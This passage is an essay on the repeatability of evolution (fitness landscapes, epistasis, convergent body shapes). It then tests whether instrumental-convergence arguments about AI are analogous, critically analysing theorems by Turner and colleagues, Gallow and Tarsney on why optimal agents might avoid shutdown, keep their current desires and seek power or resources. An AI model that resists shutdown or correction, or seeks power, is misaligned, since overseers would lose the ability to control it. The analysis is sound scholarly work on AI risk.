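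Orr (2005), in *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, used this to calculate how often two populations in identical environments would fix the same mutation, meaning that it spreads to every member. If *n* different beneficial mutations are available, the average probability is

*P* = 2/(*n* + 1)

For nine mutations this is 20%, compared with 11% if all nine were equally likely. For 99 it is 2%, compared with about 1%.

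Orr could derive the formula without knowing how large the advantages were. An organism that survives is already fairly well adapted, so the few mutations that improve on it should come from the extreme upper end of possible fitnesses. The upper ends of many common distributions, including the bell curve, have the same shape, with many small advantages and a few large ones. For that shape, the average of the squared advantages is twice the square of the average advantage, which gives the 2 in the formula.

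Das and Krug estimate conservatively that a bacterial population has several thousand beneficial mutations available. With 3,000, the formula gives two populations a less than 0.1% chance of starting with the same one. Yet in some experiments the same mutation appears repeatedly. Das and Krug attribute this to cases where Orr's assumption about the extremes fails. In some measured cases, a few mutations have advantages so much larger than the rest that they take over in most populations, however many alternatives there are. Their equations include a number α, which is lower when very large advantages are more common. When α is between 0 and 1 and *n* is large, the chance that two populations start with the same mutation is about 1 − α on average. If α is 0.5, that chance is about half, even with a million beneficial mutations available.

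That average is a poor guide to repeatability in any particular organism, because repeatability depends on how far the best mutation exceeds the others. Two species whose mutations follow the same statistical distribution can differ widely in repeatability. So evolution may be easy to predict in a species biologists have already studied but hard in its close relatives.

Das and Krug tested the theory on 48 mutations in TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. The mutations all increase resistance to cefotaxime, and researchers had already measured their benefits at four concentrations of the drug. At the lowest concentration, the chance of agreement was close to Orr's prediction. At the other three it was larger, because a strong dose increases the difference in benefit between good mutations and excellent ones. Evolution can therefore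 be more or less repeatable depending on how harsh the environment is, even for the same organism with the same available mutations.

Evolution can have many solutions at one level and only one at another. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013) argues that traits influenced by many places in the genome will generally be predictable even though the genes behind them are not. If each of ten mutations makes an animal one centimetre longer, and the best length requires exactly five of them, there are 252 ways to reach that length. If all are equally likely, two populations that reach it will have the same set of mutations 0.4% of the time.

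### Epistasis and the order of mutations

So far, we have assumed that a mutation's advantage is fixed. Under epistasis, it depends on which other mutations are present, and this can make evolution either more or less repeatable.

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in the gene for the same antibiotic-destroying enzyme. Together they increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. A population could acquire them one at a time in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The team built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, measured the resistance of each, and assumed that a mutation would spread only if it increased resistance. In 102 of the 120 orders, at least one step did not increase resistance, so selection could follow only the other 18.

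The cause was sign epistasis, in which a mutation helps in some genetic settings but has no effect or does harm in others. One of the five mutations, G238S, helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes it less stable and more likely to clump together. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. On its own, M182T gives no benefit, so selection cannot favor any order of mutations that starts with it. Once G238S has made the enzyme less stable, the stability that M182T adds becomes useful. Across the 16 combinations of the other four mutations, adding M182T increased resistance in eight and reduced it in three.

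Some of the 18 open orders are more likely than others. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all populations would follow one of four orders if every helpful mutation had the same chance of spreading, or one of two if mutations that helped more had a better chance. In *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, Roy (2009) applied the sum of squares to these paths and found that two populations would follow exactly the same one 7.8% of the time under the first assumption and 20.9% under the second. The figure would have been 0.8% if all 120 orders had been open and equally likely, so epistasis made the path far more repeatable by closing most of the alternatives.

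Roy also showed that the number of open paths is a poor measure of repeatability. If neutral mutations, which leave resistance unchanged, can spread too, 78 paths are open instead of 18. But if neutral mutations are only 1% as likely to spread as helpful ones, repeatability falls only from 7.8% to 7.4%, because populations seldom take the new paths. It falls to 1.9% if both kinds are equally likely to spread, which could happen in a population so small that chance overwhelms selection.

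All 18 paths lead to the same enzyme. Each of the other 31 variants had at least one helpful mutation available, so the landscape had a single peak and no population could get stuck below it. The outcome is therefore certain within this set of variants, even though the most optimistic estimate for the path is about 21%. Weinreich and colleagues suggested that replays of protein evolution might be surprisingly repetitive, which is a much safer conclusion about the final enzyme than about the path to it.

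### Landscapes with several peaks

Epistasis lowers repeatability when it creates more than one fitness peak. In the simplest case, two mutations, A and B, are each harmful alone but beneficial together. Suppose fitness is 1.00 with neither, 0.99 with only one, and 1.02 with both. Having neither is a peak, and having both is a higher peak. A population with neither will usually stay where it is, because gaining either mutation alone would lower its fitness.

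A population that starts with A alone is between the two peaks. It can lose A and gain 0.01 in fitness, or acquire B and gain 0.03. If both changes arise equally often, it will lose A about 25% of the time and acquire B about 75% of the time, so two such populations will end on the same peak with probability 0.0625 + 0.5625, or about 63%. Two populations that start on the same peak will always agree, and two that start on different peaks never will. On a rugged landscape, then, agreement between replays can depend entirely on whether they start from the same place.

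Measurements of large landscapes show that the effects of ruggedness vary. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers more than 15,000 variants of a short stretch of DNA to which a bacterial protein binds. Populations could reach some of its high peaks by uphill steps from only one variant, and others from more than half of the variants. The results for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that another antibiotic attacks, are more encouraging for predicting evolution. *How far can you go?* reports extensive epistasis in the enzyme, but also that populations could reach its highest peak from most starting sequences. However, even when a population can reach a peak, it may be unlikely to, because several peaks may be uphill from the same starting point.

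Epistasis can also make current fitness a poor predictor of which lineage will prevail. Blount and colleagues describe a replay of another of Lenski's populations, in which one early lineage eventually displaced a competitor that had been fitter. When researchers restarted evolution from frozen clones, the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations because of a strong interaction between mutations in two places in the genome.

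### Which mutations arise

Selection can act only on mutations that occur, and some occur much more often than others. For useful mutations rare enough to spread one at a time, Das and Krug calculate how often each takes over by multiplying the rate at which it arises by its chance of spreading. A mutation that arises ten times as often as another therefore has the same advantage as one that is ten times as likely to spread.

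Suppose mutation A gives a 4% advantage and mutation B gives 2%. If they arise equally often, A takes over first about two-thirds of the time, and *R*, the chance that the same mutation takes over first in two populations, is 56%. If B arises ten times as often, B takes over first about 83% of the time, and *R* rises to 72%. The outcome is now more repeatable, but it is usually the less beneficial mutation. A mutation may therefore recur across populations because it arises often, even when a better one is available.

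*Towards evolutionary predictions* explains that uneven mutation rates can increase parallel evolution because they reduce the number of mutations with a realistic chance of success. But if B arose only twice as often as A, its higher rate would exactly cancel A's larger advantage, and *R* would fall to 50%. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* considers the case where rates vary but no mutation has a selective advantage over another. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability of parallel evolution is e^(σ²)/*n*. When σ is 1, two populations evolve the same mutation about 2.7 times as often as they would if all the rates were equal. Doubling every rate would not change this probability, because it depends only on the relative rates.

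Population size also matters, because a larger population produces more mutations in each generation. In Lenski's populations, many beneficial mutations spread at once and compete, because each takes much longer to take over than the wait between successful mutations (about 2,000 times as long, by Krug's calculation). Orr's formula assumes instead that one beneficial mutation takes over before the next successful one appears. Mutations with large advantages tend to win the competition, so the result is more repeatable than the formula implies.

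Repeatability may fall when populations become very large, because on a rugged landscape they sometimes produce a double mutant that jumps across a valley, which opens up peaks that smaller populations cannot reach. *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (van Dijk, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeatability has increased with population size in experiments, but that theory predicts a fall for very large populations on rugged landscapes. The relationship is not settled, as the paper also cites work on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which populations of intermediate size had the most varied mutations, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

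### Shared history

The sum of squares applies to two populations with the same odds. Separate lineages may have different odds, because they carry different genes and, through epistasis, those genes change what each new mutation does. If one lineage takes option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the other with probability *q*ᵢ, they agree with probability Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. Replays of a single lineage cannot show how often it would agree with another. Suppose one lineage takes the first of two options 90% of the time and the other takes it 10% of the time. Two replays of either lineage would match 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01), but the two lineages would match each other only 18% of the time (0.09 + 0.09).

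High-altitude birds show the effect in nature. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, can help a bird in thin air by binding oxygen more tightly. In 2016 Chandrasekhar Natarajan, Jay Storz and colleagues compared 28 pairs of related birds, each with one bird from high altitude and one from low altitude. In 22 pairs, the high-altitude bird's main haemoglobin bound oxygen significantly more tightly.

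The biochemist Max Perutz predicted in 1983 that adaptations of haemoglobin would usually come from a few changes at key positions in the protein. If he was right, the same changes should have appeared in many of the birds. The team tested the changes in the laboratory and found only four positions where repeated changes contributed to the tighter binding. The improvement usually came from changes that did not recur or that lay outside Perutz's key positions. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2018) described a later comparison of Andean and Himalayan birds in which the function was again highly repeatable, much more so than the mutations.

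High-altitude birds could have evolved different haemoglobin mutations because many mutations work equally well, or because a mutation that works in one species fails in another. Researchers tested one of the repeated changes in reconstructed ancestral haemoglobins. Several high-altitude hummingbirds and an unrelated songbird, the black-throated flowerpiercer, have the same amino acid, serine, at position 83 of one of the protein's chains. Putting serine there improved oxygen binding in the reconstructed haemoglobins of the hummingbirds' ancestor and a relatively recent ancestor of the flowerpiercer. It had no detectable effect in the haemoglobin of the ancestor of all living birds, which lived roughly 100 million years ago. Other changes in the two lineages had made this one useful, so it may not help high-altitude birds whose ancestors lacked those changes.

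The same decline appears at the level of genes. In pooled estimates from published studies of natural populations, the probability that two lineages adapt through the same gene is about 0.8 for the pairs that separated most recently and 0.1 to 0.4 for those that separated earliest. Even the lower figures are high given how many genes an animal or plant has. Lineages that separated very long ago still seem to have only a few suitable genes for some tasks.

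### Conditional convergence

Shared history can also provide a feature that a whole group of solutions requires. Tunas, some fast sharks, whales and the extinct ichthyosaurs independently evolved a thunniform, or tuna-like, body. It is thick in the middle and tapers at both ends, with a narrow stalk in front of a crescent-shaped tail. Dolphins, which are whales, have much the same shape. *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas* compared the dimensions of the animals' vertebrae and found that all four groups also share skeletal features, such as a backbone that is thick for its length.

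These are good cases of convergence, since the four groups have very different relatives and none inherited the shape from another. But all four inherited a backbone from a common ancestor. A thick backbone cannot evolve in an animal that has no backbone to thicken, and the thunniform way of swimming relies on muscles that bend the spine to drive the tail. The convergence is therefore conditional. The chance that a lineage evolves this body can be written as

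P(body) = P(backbone) × P(body | backbone)

where the last term is the chance of the body given a backbone. Four independent origins are evidence about the last term only. Suppose it were as high as 0.9 for vertebrates that hunt by fast swimming in open water. If the backbone itself had only a 1% chance of evolving, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.9%. Finding a fifth or sixth thunniform vertebrate would not change that, because it would have inherited the same backbone.

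Squid have no backbone and swim fast by squirting water, usually travelling tail first. They too have streamlined bodies, so streamlining appears to depend mostly on the physics of moving through water. But they have nothing like a tuna's tail, which suggests that this kind of tail also depends on having a backbone. The thunniform animals also differ from one another because of their history. Sharks and ichthyosaurs beat their tails from side to side, while whales beat theirs up and down because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed that way when they ran.

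Conditional convergence is probably common, since complex traits usually build on older ones. Trees, for instance, have evolved many times, but only among plants with vascular tissue to carry water. The whole sequence, from enabling feature to later trait, may still be repeatable if the enabling feature evolves readily. To find out whether it does, biologists need to know how often lineages without the feature have evolved it or a substitute for it.

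### Is the explanation circular?

Biologists can use adaptive landscapes to explain almost any result if they draw the landscape afterwards. They can say that twelve populations climbed the same peak if they end up alike, or that there were several peaks if they end up different. Gould found the same fault in explanations that credited the survivors of the Cambrian with better design after the fact.

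The suggestion that Lenski's populations are climbing different fitness peaks is based on the lasting differences in fitness between them, but the populations could instead be at different heights on the same peak. Using separate peaks to explain those differences is circular unless there is other evidence that the peaks exist.

The objection is much weaker when researchers measure the landscape directly. Weinreich and colleagues built every combination of their five mutations, including ones that might never arise in nature, and tested each against the antibiotic. This procedure did not guarantee that most of the orders would be closed. If every mutation had helped regardless of which others were present, all 120 orders would have been open.

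The result still depends partly on hindsight, because the team chose these five mutations for their large joint effect. The experiment shows how a population could reach that enzyme, but not that it would do so when thousands of other mutations are available. Weinreich and colleagues also measured resistance to only one drug, while bacteria in hospitals and in nature encounter many.

Researchers can also test whether measured benefits predict which mutations evolve. Das and Krug point out that the mutation with the largest effect in the antibiotic data also appeared in most of the replicate populations when Van Dijk and colleagues let bacteria evolve resistance. The measurements and the evolution experiments were separate, so this agreement is not circular.

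Researchers can test even a landscape inferred from evolved populations by using it to predict something that was not used to infer it. *Analysis of the evolution of resistance to multiple antibiotics* infers a landscape for *E. coli* from resistance to eight drugs, without using genetic data. Its peaks corresponded to different mechanisms of resistance, and under three of the drugs the populations evolved in the directions the landscape implied. The study also shows how the landscape might be used to steer evolution by changing the drugs. Steering would be a demanding test, because a landscape that only redescribed past results would not reliably predict the effects of a new sequence of treatments.

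Nobody can measure the survival of ichthyosaurs or let them evolve again. McGhee's argument from drag is still not circular, because engineers can measure the drag on models of different shapes without knowing how many animals evolved each shape. But drag cannot explain why a lineage came to propel itself with a tail instead of a jet of water.

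## Is the argument for convergent instrumental goals the same kind of argument?

Biologists who study convergence compare lineages that started out different but faced the same problem. Sharks and dolphins, for example, look alike because the ancestors of both had to move fast through water. Theorists of instrumental convergence vary the problem instead. They imagine many agents in the same situation, each with a different final goal, and ask what all of them would do to reach their goals.

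The two arguments need different kinds of evidence. A biologist has to observe whether lineages converge, because a population may get stuck on a low fitness peak or never produce the right mutation. A theorist of instrumental goals usually assumes an ideal agent that picks the best available option, so its history cannot keep it from choosing that option. The theorist can then calculate the share of goals for which an option is best, after describing the options and deciding how to count goals.

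Arbital suggests a definition based on counting all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions. A class of strategies is convergent if the best findable strategy seems to fall inside it for at least 90% of those programs. Nobody could carry out this count for the real world, so in practice people have to rely on intuition about which strategies would score best under most of the programs.

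### Traits that suit almost any way of life

The closer biological counterpart to a convergent instrumental goal is a trait that helps in nearly every way of life, such as storing energy, sensing the surroundings or repairing damage. Plants store starch, animals store fat, and many bacteria store similar reserves. Nearly all cells repair their DNA. Grazers, predators and parasites all benefit from these abilities, although they live very differently.

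Such traits are often poor examples of convergent evolution. Some DNA repair probably goes back to the last common ancestor of all living things, so its presence in a million species may reflect a single origin. A shared origin matters less here, because the question is whether the trait is useful in many ways of life, not how easily it evolves. Losses are better evidence of that usefulness than origins are. Fish living in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, and tapeworms, which absorb food that their hosts have digested, have no gut. Since lineages can lose an organ that takes a lot of energy to maintain once it stops being useful, a trait that nearly all of them have kept was probably useful to most of them, unless losing it would have disrupted something else.

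Even then, there are exceptions. Half of Lenski's bacterial populations evolved defects in DNA repair, probably because cells that mutated more often sometimes produced a very useful mutation, and the defect spread with it. A more direct test would grow populations of one strain in a hundred different environments and look for changes that evolved in most of them.

But even that experiment would differ from the theorists' argument. In nature, enough organisms have to survive long enough to reproduce, so selection favours self-protection whatever else they do. An arbitrarily chosen final goal has no such requirement built in. For example, an agent might want only to finish one task and not care what happens to it afterwards. So self-protection in organisms doesn't show that most goals would give an agent a reason to protect itself.

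### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues derive a tendency to avoid shutdown without assuming that the agent values survival. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function *R* gives each state a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward *t* steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

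They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step. The average is over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well an agent could do from a state if its goal were drawn at random.

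Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in the one it prefers, gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With *n* options, the chance that every reward is below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the highest reward averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Three options give 3/4 and nine give 9/10, so each new option adds less than the one before.

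A state also adds less to an agent's power if the agent cannot stay there. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can either remain in its current state or alternate between it and a second state, so it can visit the second only every other step. If the agent is very patient, its power is 7/12, which is between the values for having one state where it can stay and having two.

These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn, but the theorem does not. For example, one path might lead to a single end state and another to a choice of two. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the second path. Any three different numbers would give the same result. In general, if one set of end states contains a copy of a smaller set, swapping rewards between the matching states turns any reward function that favours the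 smaller set into one that favours the larger set. At least half of the rearrangements of any reward function therefore make the larger set at least as good, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

Turner and colleagues apply this to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent typically cannot leave the shutdown state, and there are usually many other states it could end up in. In Pac-Man, if going left means being caught by a ghost, most reward functions make it better to go another way, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

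The mathematics applies equally to shutdown and to any other single resting place. For example, a robot that can stop anywhere in a room will usually have a better place to stop than the exact centre. But the robot can cross the centre on its way there, whereas an agent that cannot undo its own shutdown has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

The definition of power does not guarantee that the best action is the one that gains more of it. In the paper's counterexample, going north keeps three end states within reach, for a power of 3/4, while going north-east keeps only two of them, for a power of 2/3. But going north is a detour for an agent that wants either of those two, so most goals favour going north-east, to the less powerful position. Going north is the best choice only if the third end state is the best, which happens one time in three.

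### One shutdown and nine ways to continue

Now suppose there are ten possible end states, each equally likely to be the one the agent likes best. Shutdown leads to one of them, and continuing to operate lets the agent choose among the other nine. An optimal agent will therefore continue nine times out of ten. It doesn't need a desire to survive, because it continues only when it prefers an end state that shutdown would prevent.

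With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 after shutdown and 9/10 if it continues. The second figure is also the probability that the agent continues, because the average of the highest of nine such numbers equals the chance that a tenth number falls below the highest one.

The 90% figure depends on several assumptions. The agent has to know where its actions lead and always choose the best one. It must be able to reach any of the nine end states reliably, and its reward must depend only on which end state it reaches. Resisting shutdown must also not reduce that reward. If it reduced the reward by a tenth of the reward scale, the chance of continuing would fall to about 80%, and a reduction of four-tenths would lower it to about 50%.

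The figure also depends on how one counts end states. Turner and colleagues' examples treat shutdown as a single end state, which suits a video game better than the real world. The world goes on after an agent is shut down, and the agent may care what happens in it. If shutdown could lead to nine different futures, depending on what people did next, and the agent could choose among them before it was switched off, there would be nine end states on each side and the chance of continuing would be 50%. Biologists have the same difficulty with the repeatability of evolution, which depends on the level of description.

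Finally, the ten end states have to be equally likely to be the best. If developers could train half of their systems to prefer shutdown to every alternative when asked to shut down, at most half would keep running, however many alternatives they had.

### Trained goals and imperfect agents

The theorem gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good one, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of design is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

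Arbital makes a similar concession with the example of an oak tree. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even though most other goals they might have had would favour doing so. Arbital treats instrumental convergence as a fact about the range of possible agents, which implies that developers would have to build the exceptions deliberately, but not that they would fail. But a trained system may acquire a goal that differs from its reward function, like the agent that learned to collect keys, so even a well-chosen reward function does not fully determine what the system will pursue.

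An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function that adds up the value the agent places on the final state of each region. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region but can gather more resources there than it uses up in doing so. Gathering them never lowers its utility, and raises it if the best plan for another region requires those resources. This holds for any goal that fits the description, so the model avoids counting goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use it to answer critics who expected intelligent machines to trade with people or leave them alone. In the model, an agent trades only as long as trading brings in more resources than taking them by force.

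The conclusion covers only agents that place no value on the region they take resources from. This is a large restriction, much like the one on tuna-shaped bodies, which converged among animals that already had backbones. The model cannot be used to determine whether a trained system would be indifferent to the places where people live.

The other omission is imperfect agents. Turner and colleagues note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but an example in their appendix shows how imperfection can reverse a result. In the example, an agent can go left or right and has an astronomical number of actions to choose from. The left has two outcomes, and half of the actions lead to each. The right has three outcomes, but two of them each require one particular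 action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect agent has more power on the right (3/4 against 2/3). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so it has only one usable option on the right. Its power there is 1/2, and it would do better to go left.

Natural selection is limited in the same way, because it can act only on mutations that occur. An option may make no difference to an evolving population or a system in training if the process almost never finds it.

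### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, an assumption many critics reject, and asks how much one could then predict about its choices. In his model, a desire assigns a number to each complete history of the world. Before learning the agent's desires, an observer expects every history to satisfy them equally well, regards high and low values as equally likely, and cannot infer how much the agent values one history from how much it values another.

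Under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse. But when there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best of all. Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased in three ways:

- **It would tend to leave less to chance.** An act with a certain result is worth whatever the agent thinks of that result, which may be wonderful or terrible. An act with many possible results is worth their average, which is usually middling and so less likely to beat every alternative.
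- **It would tend to keep its present desires.** Suppose new desires would lead it to choose *a*, while its present ones leave it free to choose either *a* or *b*. If it keeps them it gets the better of two histories, and if it changes them it gets a third. With independent random values, keeping them is better two times in three.
- **It would tend to make choices that allow more choices later.** Suppose the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, it will wait on the first day unless the first prize is its favourite, which is the ten-end-state example in another form.

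Gallow describes these as biases because they make a choice more likely than it would be if every option had the same chance, though it may still be unlikely. He points out that people asked for a number up to a billion may favour round numbers, but we still shouldn't expect them to choose 500,000,000. In his example with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a single decision among *n* acts, every act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% when there are three.

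He also denies that a bias towards more choices amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans therefore begin by playing, so a bias towards more choices favours risking its life. The example shows that the two biases can conflict, but they conflict here because the safe option leaves nothing more to decide. In most real situations, an agent that stayed safe would still have plenty of choices later.

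The biases can also conflict. A plan to eliminate humanity might protect an agent's future options, but people would respond unpredictably, so the plan would leave a lot to chance. Gallow concludes that random desires give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, one reader described a long series of decisions in which an agent could improve its technology or gather resources early on. The reader expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that such a case would involve two opposing biases. More plans would begin with the power-seeking step, but those plans would also leave more to chance. He did not know which effect would be larger.

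The reader then objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts compares single plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about classes of plans. Either of two plans might be equally likely to beat the other, yet nearly all of the best plans might begin by improving technology. The objection is sound. In the example with ten end states, any one of the nine reached by continuing has an even chance of being preferred to shutdown, but the best of the nine is preferred 90% of the time. To set Gallow's two biases aside, the reader also proposed a world without chance, where better technology makes each later change to the world ten times as large without adding to the number of actions. The reader reasonably expected most random goals to favour technology there too, but did not prove it.

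Other readers objected to the assumption that the agent's opinions of different histories are independent. An agent that likes one world will probably like others that resemble it. If the nine end states in the example were so similar that the agent valued them all equally, continuing would be best only half the time, because the nine would count as one alternative. Biologists make the same correction when they don't count 500 closely related species as 500 separate trials.

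One reader went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces. Gallow had told another critic that he used the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the thesis, and had asked what a better one would be. In his paper, he accepts that it is fair to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something random. He also concludes that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems are likely to have, so he and his critics are closer on this point than the exchange suggests.

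### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to identify what is true in it. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At each point, every strategy the agent could follow gives a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

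He represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never assigns every outcome the same value. He defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions. More power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

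Whether power is convergent then depends on what it means for position A to give more power than position B:

| What "more power" means | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and more if one relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
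| A would extend B's range in every direction if one relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that more agents will choose the position with more options. Suppose A offers extra lotteries, but any agent that prefers the first outcome to the second would rank them all below one of B's lotteries. Half of all random agents might have that preference, and then A's extra options would not make it the more popular choice.

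Survival fits the first definition with a little idealisation. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery is available to it. A surviving agent could perhaps get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it would also have others to choose from. If so, survival is strictly convergent. Similar reasoning applies to free information, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Tarsney thinks the case for money, energy and computing power is a bit more tenuous, since it assumes that these resources help with every possible end.

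Tarsney and Gallow seem to disagree because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets an agent care about which choice it made, so surviving and doing nothing is never exactly the same outcome as being destroyed. The lotteries available after survival therefore never include the one available after destruction, and Tarsney's first definition does not apply. Gallow's description allows for more possible goals, but Tarsney's is more useful if one thinks few real agents would care about the difference.

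Gallow also complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is bound to be useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney agrees that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they still explain why survival and information are useful to so many agents. They also imply that an agent that would gain power in every direction will accept a small enough risk to get it. That answers the charge of triviality, but it leaves open how much risk a particular agent would accept.

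Tarsney's negative result is more damaging to the thesis as a tool for prediction. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent even in a modest sense, because different kinds of power serve different goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome succeeds with probability 1 in the first position and about 0.92 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it with probability of about 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which position a random agent would choose.

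The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about a system with a good chance of dominating the world than about one that must operate among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He also points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. But that figure would need justification, and he does not claim that real systems will have random goals.

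An agent might also dislike power-seeking for its own sake. Tarsney argues that if an observer knows nothing about the agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. But if developers deliberately train systems to avoid seeking power, the observer knows something about their goals, and the two are no longer equally likely.

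### Which biological findings bear on the argument

Further origins of eyes or wings would not change any of these results. They would show that different lineages can reach the same solution to one problem, whereas the results assume that an ideal agent finds the best solution. The anoles of the Caribbean and replay experiments that start from identical populations do not change the results either. The share of goals that favour continuing over shutdown does not depend on whether Gould was right that evolution would turn out differently a second time or Conway Morris was right that it would turn out much the same.

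Comparisons across many ways of life are more relevant. If lineages have kept an ability through great changes in how they live, and lost it only in special circumstances, that is evidence that the ability is useful for many purposes. Such evidence is good for broad abilities such as storing energy and sensing, but poor for self-preservation, because reproduction almost always requires it.

Biology may be most useful for understanding optimisers that are not ideal, which the theorems do not cover. The citrate in Lenski's flasks was a resource that an agent with almost any goal might want, yet only one of the 12 populations evolved to grow on it, partly because selection could not favour the enabling mutations for a future benefit. A planner could have worked out that the citrate was worth reaching and taken the intermediate steps before they brought any benefit.

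The experiment therefore gives us reason not to infer that a trained system will acquire a resource just because the resource would be useful to it. This applies most directly to a tendency that training has to build up through small rewarded changes, and much less to a system that can already plan, since such a system may choose a means that its training never rewarded.

Evidence about how motivations arise could matter even more, because all the formal results depend on which goals agents have. Random goals represent ignorance, and neither natural selection nor training draws goals at random. If similar conditions reliably gave unrelated animals similar motivations, that would be a reason to assume a narrower range of goals than a random draw. But the motivations of animals that had to survive and breed might still be a poor guide to those of a machine that did not.

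## Do animals' goals converge as their bodies do?

Animals with very different bodies share many broad motives, such as eating and avoiding injury, but their preferences in mates vary much more. It is harder to tell which of these motives evolved separately than which wings did, because motives leave no fossils. Researchers have to infer them from what an animal will work for or put up with.

### Food, injury and territory

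*The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* notes that, in principle, every animal that can move approaches the resources it needs and avoids harm. Many animals also weigh one motive against another. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some heated to 55°C. The bees mostly avoided the hot feeders when all the sugar water was equally sweet, but used them more when the unheated feeders held a weaker solution. Octopuses learn to avoid places where they were hurt. In 2021, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid in a chamber they had preferred, and they stopped preferring it. Injured octopuses also came to favour a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic. Rats and mice behave much the same way in such tests.

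The last common ancestor of bees, octopuses and mammals had to eat, and it probably already had nerves that made it approach food and back away from damage. These results may therefore not have three independent origins, even though the animals are such distant relatives. Part of the evidence is dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. *A role for dopamine in the peripheral sensory processing* reports that dopamine has common functions in reward, attention and the choice of actions on both main branches of the animals with left and right sides, one of which includes vertebrates and the other insects and molluscs. In vertebrates, dopamine works largely through the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select movements. Lampreys have surprisingly similar basal ganglia, although their line split from that of other vertebrates about 560 million years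 ago.

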